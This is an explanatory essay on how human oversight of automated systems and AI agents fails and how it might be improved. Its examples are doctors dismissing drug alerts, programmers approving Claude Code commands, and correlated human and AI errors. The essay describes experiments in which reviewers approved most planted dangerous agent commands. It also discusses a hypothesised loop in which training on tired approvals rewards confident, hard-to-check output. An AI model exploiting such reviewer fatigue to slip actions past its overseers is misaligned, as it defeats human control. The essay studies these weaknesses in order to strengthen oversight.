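Bainbridge's essay is best known for arguing that skills and knowledge fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine run a plant may no longer be able to run it well. The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual treatment, which requires above-average skill at a point when lack of practice has left the operator below average. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned to run a plant by hand.

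She also thought checking a computer's decisions could be an "impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people, no person can confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which relies on the human judgement the company considered inadequate.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which people rarely need to correct, may need the most spending on training. She based this argument on other people's research and did not test it in an experiment. The Berlin experiment later gave some support to the point about taking over, since students with the more automated aid had particular trouble returning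 to manual work at night.

### Doctors who dismiss warnings

Hospital software often warns doctors about allergies or drug interactions when they prescribe a drug, and they dismiss most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90% and links them to false alarms and low clinical relevance.

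Many of the warnings deserve to be dismissed. At one large academic hospital, doctors received an average of 48 per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, reviewers found that most warnings were accurate, but many did not matter for the particular patient.

If an insignificant warning counts as wrong output, the software at that hospital was right 8% of the time, so a doctor who dismissed every warning without reading it would be right in 92% of cases. When a machine is usually wrong, dismissing all its warnings does protect patients, mostly from needless changes to their treatment.

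But about four of the 48 warnings mattered. A doctor who dismissed 87% of them at random would dismiss three of those four, while a discerning doctor could have the same override rate and keep all four. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false warnings can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also overlook the true ones.

Doctors can be more selective when a warning is narrowly targeted. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall, 60% when the patient already had such a drug on record and 4% when the patient did not. They overrode a smaller share for patients who break the drugs down most slowly (30%) than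 for those with a milder impairment (39%).

The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there is no sign that these doctors gradually stopped paying attention. The figures don't show whether each override was right, since a patient who has tolerated a painkiller before may still be harmed by it later.

### Programmers who approve commands

People who supervise AI agents mostly approve the agents' requests. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of approval fatigue. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported an approval rate of 97%.

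A high approval rate does not by itself mean that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Users of the same program rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or want changes to plans more often.

Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

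If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% would stop one dangerous command for about every 7,400 requests reviewed. At five seconds per request, that would take around ten hours, or 28 hours with a catch rate of 5%.

The result warrants caution, partly because Anthropic published it to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If testers who approved quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth request, some of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than habituation. But even 17% is very low for commands that the researchers chose because they were clearly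 dangerous.

The testers would also have added little as a second check, because they had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated system let through.

Doctors dismiss drug warnings and programmers approve agents' commands for much the same reason. The click lets them get on with their work. Both habits are usually right, since most of the warnings don't matter and most of the commands are harmless, so the argument from defaults applies to both. But the habit that protects a patient from a pointless warning would also let an agent run a dangerous command.

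### The claim that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. A user has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee the consequences, while also trying to get a job done. Repeated approval requests tire the user, and handing work to the agent leaves fewer chances to practise the skills needed to judge it.

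They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, a tired person's quick "yes" rewards output that sounds confident and is easy to skim. Later versions of the machine might then make careful review even harder.

This position paper reports no new experiment. The evidence that automation weakens vigilance is old and fairly strong, and Anthropic's figures fit approval fatigue. The evidence on lost skill comes largely from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than from people who spent months approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it in a deployed agent.

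One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to review agents better. Anthropic's testers worked in single sessions, so their results can't settle whether people can learn this.

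### Checks that take seconds

The most serious allegation of rapid approval concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the report, the check mainly consisted of confirming that the target was a man, and the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

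The army disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts are hard to verify from outside because of the officers' anonymity and the army's secrecy.

If the officers were right, more time would not by itself have improved the check much. Confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the program has picked out a woman or a child. It can't reveal that a man is a civilian with a similar name or an old phone number. To find that out, an officer would need other evidence and a reason to look for it.

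### Fewer prompts

Several developers want to reserve human attention for the decisions that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval, and that Microsoft would pass only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software blocks the worst actions, allows the safest and refers the rest to a person. Claude Code already uses a version of this design, with five levels of permission. The design depends on accurate sorting.

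The low-prevalence effect is a reason to expect that asking for approval less often helps. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter removes 95% of the harmless requests and none of the dangerous ones. Of every 1,000 requests, the person then sees about 51, one of which is dangerous. Dangerous requests are still rare, but they are about 20 times as common as before among the requests the person sees.

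The hospital that showed doctors 48 warnings per admission redesigned its system and cut the number by 75%, after which doctors accepted the new system better. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often three levels of alert at a specialist hospital stopped a prescription.

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
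|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but accounted for only 1.3% of the prescriptions stopped, so the hospital could have removed them and still stopped nearly as many prescriptions. Labelling every alert mandatory wouldn't necessarily make doctors heed it, because the alert levels also differed in the problems they covered and perhaps in how easily a doctor could get past them.

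### Planted errors

Forcing people to take longer does not fix the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list failed attempts, including making people wait before answering, filming them while they searched and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Adding targets did help.

In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays, most of which contained a T, and showed students the correct answer after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In this case they slowed down because they expected to find a T, taking 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 to conclude that there was none.

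The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, their improvement on each letter depended on how many of the planted targets matched it. Planting fake citations in a lawyer's AI-written briefs might therefore help the lawyer notice fake citations, but not a misread statute. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* adds that an earlier version of the method, which Wolfe and colleagues tested, also increased false alarms. For a reviewer of machine output, that would mean a higher f.

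Airports already use planted errors. Many countries require software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, though performance data are secret and the airports may have differed in other ways. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

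Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling people straight away which errors were planted, as airports do, should reduce that risk. Planting errors also takes time. A machine that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in every 1,000 outputs. To raise the share of errors to 10%, a company would have to add 100 planted errors to those 1,000 outputs, in the hope that people catch more of the ten real ones.

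### Limits on caseload

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts that divide long jobs among several people. They also suggest planting errors and using the ones a person misses to decide when that person should stop, which would allow for people tiring at different rates. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

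Mitchell and colleagues did not test these limits on people who approve agents' actions, so the case for them rests mainly on research into vigilance. The right limit probably depends on the work. The Swedish nurses made nearly the same decisions after 26 calls as after four, but each call involved a conversation with a worried person. Anthropic's testers saw one permission request after another, and capping each session at 50 requests would at best have kept the share of dangerous commands they caught near 17%.

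## Whether human errors and inconsistency protect

Limits on caseload make sense only if reviewers' mistakes do harm. A person who makes different mistakes from a machine may notice the machine's errors, and many such people may not all repeat them. Simple human rules of thumb also sometimes beat complicated models. These benefits rarely come from the mistakes themselves, although some people think they do.

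### Mistakes on different cases

Suppose a machine and a person separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 100 wrong and the person gets 200 wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so a disagreement signals an error. How useful that signal is depends on how many of the machine's errors the person also makes.

| Machine errors the person shares | Disagreements | Machine errors among them | Accuracy if someone resolves every disagreement correctly | Share to resolve correctly to match the machine alone |
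|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 100% | 67% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 80 | 98% | 69% |
| 80 | 140 | 20 | 92% | 86% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

A person who is wrong twice as often as the machine can therefore expose all of its errors, but someone still has to work out which one is right when they disagree. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 85% accuracy in every row, which is worse than always accepting the machine's answer.

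The person exposes machine errors by being right where the machine is wrong, and their own mistakes contribute nothing to this. In the top row, those mistakes cause 200 of the 300 disagreements, and all 200 are false alarms. A person who made only 100 mistakes, none of them shared with the machine, would expose the same machine errors with half as many false alarms.

Human and machine errors are also independent less often than one might expect, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The machine gets 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones right, and the person gets 95% and 65%. Overall, the machine is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Even if neither influences the other, both would be wrong on about 32 of every 1,000 questions, compared with 20 if their errors were independent.

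Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recall in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that software engineers once hoped separately written versions of a program would fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together much more often than expected by chance.

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and a language model err on the same cases before adopting the model. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. That overlap is about twice what independent errors would produce, and they would treat it as a warning. But the clinician is still right on 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, compared with about 68 if the errors were independent, so a second opinion keeps most of its value.

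The audit would also need a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as would be expected if their errors were independent. They calculate that a model whose errors were truly independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### How differently people and machines fail

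In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared 145 people with five image-recognition programs on 4,800 distorted pictures. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the judgements of a person and a program, and about 0.7 between those of two people or two programs. A person paired with a program could outperform two people or two programs, even if one partner was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy was fairly small.

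A statistical model in that study combined the person's and the program's answers, so nobody had to decide which answer to trust. The model used confidence ratings from both and corrected for each side's typical errors. On the least distorted pictures, it was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% without the confidence ratings and the correction.

Language models may fail more like people because they learn from human writing. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems missed the leading diagnosis in eight of 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case missed it too. Eight cases are very few, and they were probably the hardest. According to Amoei and colleagues, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison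 on 2,133 written cases, found that physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other.

These comparisons mostly concern people and machines working separately, and the difference can shrink when one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. They also cite a trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in AI.

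People can also misjudge how strongly agreement with a machine suggests that an answer is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. In the table of 1,000 questions, a person and a machine with independent errors agree 740 times and are wrong in 20 of those cases, or one in 37. If they share 80 errors, they agree 860 times and are wrong in about one in 11 of those cases, so someone who assumes independence will trust their agreement far too much.

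### Many judges instead of one

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations relying on the same program, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens.

In the model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the first firm takes the top-ranked candidate and the second gets the runner-up. If both use human evaluators, the second firm chooses from the remaining candidates using its own evaluator's independent ranking.

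Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely the further it is from the true order. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The two people hired are worth 12.42 in total on average if the firms use separate human evaluators, and 12.36 if they share the algorithm. But each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both will use it and end up slightly worse off than if both had used human evaluators.

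The loss in this example is only half of one per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the evaluators. One that put the best candidate first 65% of the time would raise the total to 12.76. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

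Firms that buy different AI systems to avoid monoculture may still get similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

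Forecasts show a similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

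A second AI system can make the same mistakes as the first, which is a good reason not to replace a human reviewer with one just because it is more accurate. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark another's answers, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too.

However, agreement alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, since they may agree just because they all get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. But if every firm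 had ranked applicants perfectly, 75% would have got no interview, because all the firms would have interviewed the same quarter.

Human inconsistency can help a person whom a machine has wrongly rejected everywhere. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects an applicant at 40 firms, and each firm's reviewer independently has a 5% chance of reversing the decision. There is an 87% chance that at least one reviewer will reverse it. Even random mistakes help, because the applicant needs only one firm to depart from the program. But the reviewers would also reverse 5% of the correct rejections, and the firms could get the same effect by giving a few interviews by lottery.

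The calculation also assumes that reviewers differ in which rejections they would reverse. If all 40 would reverse the same 5%, the applicant's chance falls from 87% to 5%. People's errors do overlap. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Simulated committees of these participants, deciding by majority vote, were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent. AI help during the task made the remaining errors more varied, so machine advice doesn't always make people's errors more alike.

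### The same wrong mark

Reviewers often all see the same machine output, which can push many of them in the same direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five parts were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grader, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

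The researchers called the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct mark the "grading fairness gap". It measures how accurate the marks are, not a difference between groups of students.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

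A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have a gap of 3. On average, teachers therefore corrected only about half of the error in harsh marks, and less when they thought an AI had given the mark. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference.

Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap for harsh marks, based on an estimate adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. The simple averages differ by 0.20, or 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

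Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the result, because teachers could work out the right mark by counting from the list. Random carelessness also wouldn't depend on whether the label named a colleague or an AI. The researchers think harshness made the AI seem more competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders' ability higher than the AI's in both situations, and the teachers gave these ratings only after marking. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the label mattered than it is for any explanation of why.

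The teachers marked a single piece of work in a survey, so they may be more careful with their own students. Still, a school probably couldn't rely on differences among its teachers to cancel out a harsh grading program, because the program's mark would lead most of them to mark lower.

### Rules of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of simple human rules, such as take-the-best for choosing between two options. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether one is the national capital, and stops at the first clue that favours one city.

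In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 data sets. Regression was right more often on the data used to fit it (77%, against 75% for take-the-best) but less often on new cases (68%, against 71%).

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

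expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable error.

A method's bias is how far off its answers are on average, and its variance is how much they would change if it had learned from a different sample. A complicated method can fit the world more closely, which lowers its bias, but with little data it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance.

Suppose patients on a new hospital ward stay 12 days on average, with a standard deviation of six days. A nurse always estimates the average at ten days, so her squared error is 4. An administrator averages the stays of the first n patients. This estimate is unbiased, with an expected squared error of 36/n. After four patients that error is 9, so the nurse's rule is better. After nine patients the two errors are equal, and after 36 the administrator's is 1.

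The nurse's rule does well early on because it is simple and she applies it every time. If she instead said 8 days on half of her shifts and 12 on the others, her average estimate would still be 10, but the added variance would double her expected squared error from 4 to 8.

A doctor with a good rule of thumb might therefore catch errors made by a program that has seen few relevant cases, for example early in an epidemic of a new disease. The doctor would catch more of these errors by applying the rule consistently.

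### The cost of inconsistency

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein apply similar arithmetic to human judgement in their 2021 book *Noise*. The average squared error of a group of judgements is bias² + noise², so noise adds to the error whatever the bias is.

Noise can be measured by giving the same cases to several professionals who normally work separately. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same policy to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, such as one underwriter quoting $10,000 and another $17,600. These errors don't cancel out for the company, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money.

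Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that removing a judge's inconsistency can improve the judgements. He studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that predicted the clinician's own judgements from the scores. On average, the formulas diagnosed the patients slightly more accurately than the clinicians they imitated.

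This sounds paradoxical, since the formula knew only what it had learned from the clinician. But it applied the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores to every patient, without the lapses. If the departures from the formula are pure noise, then

judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × judge's consistency,

where accuracy is the correlation with the truth and consistency is the correlation between the judge and the formula. A formula with an accuracy of 0.40 and a judge with a consistency of 0.80 give the judge an accuracy of 0.32.

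If the clinicians' departures had mostly reflected insight, the clinicians would have outperformed the formulas. But Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test scores, so they had no private information. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did perform better when they were given contextual information. A reviewer's departure from routine is useful when it responds to information the machine lacks, as Petrov's did.

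Combining several people's judgements makes noise less harmful, because independent errors partly cancel. The average of four equally noisy, independent estimates has half the noise of one. But usually only one person reviews a machine's output, so no other judgements offset that person's mistakes.

### What people and AI achieve together

If human and machine errors usually complemented each other, people working with AI should do better than people or AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

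| Comparison | Average difference | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
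| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI, which is also where the formula for accuracy after review most favours human reviewers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. If people's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always knew which answer to trust would have reached 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People with the AI came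 close to that on the birds but not on the reviews, where they had little basis for telling which answer was right.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations because measured scores contain some error, and picking the better of two scores tends to pick the luckier one. That could explain part of a small average loss, but is unlikely to explain why the results differ so much between tasks where people are better and tasks where the AI is better. The averages also don't give missed machine errors the extra weight a hospital might.

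*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The same researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone (range −0.52 to −0.18). These results don't support the idea that newer systems work better with people, which the 2022 and 2023 studies could have suggested.

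Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. AI agents also ran the searches and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

People and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of the task. Experiments that divide the work this way may also differ in other respects, so the comparison can't show that the division caused the improvement. But dividing the work gives people a job other than reviewing the AI's output. When a lawyer interviews the client while an AI system searches old cases, the work draws on two different abilities, and the lawyer doesn't have to guess which of two answers to the same question is right.
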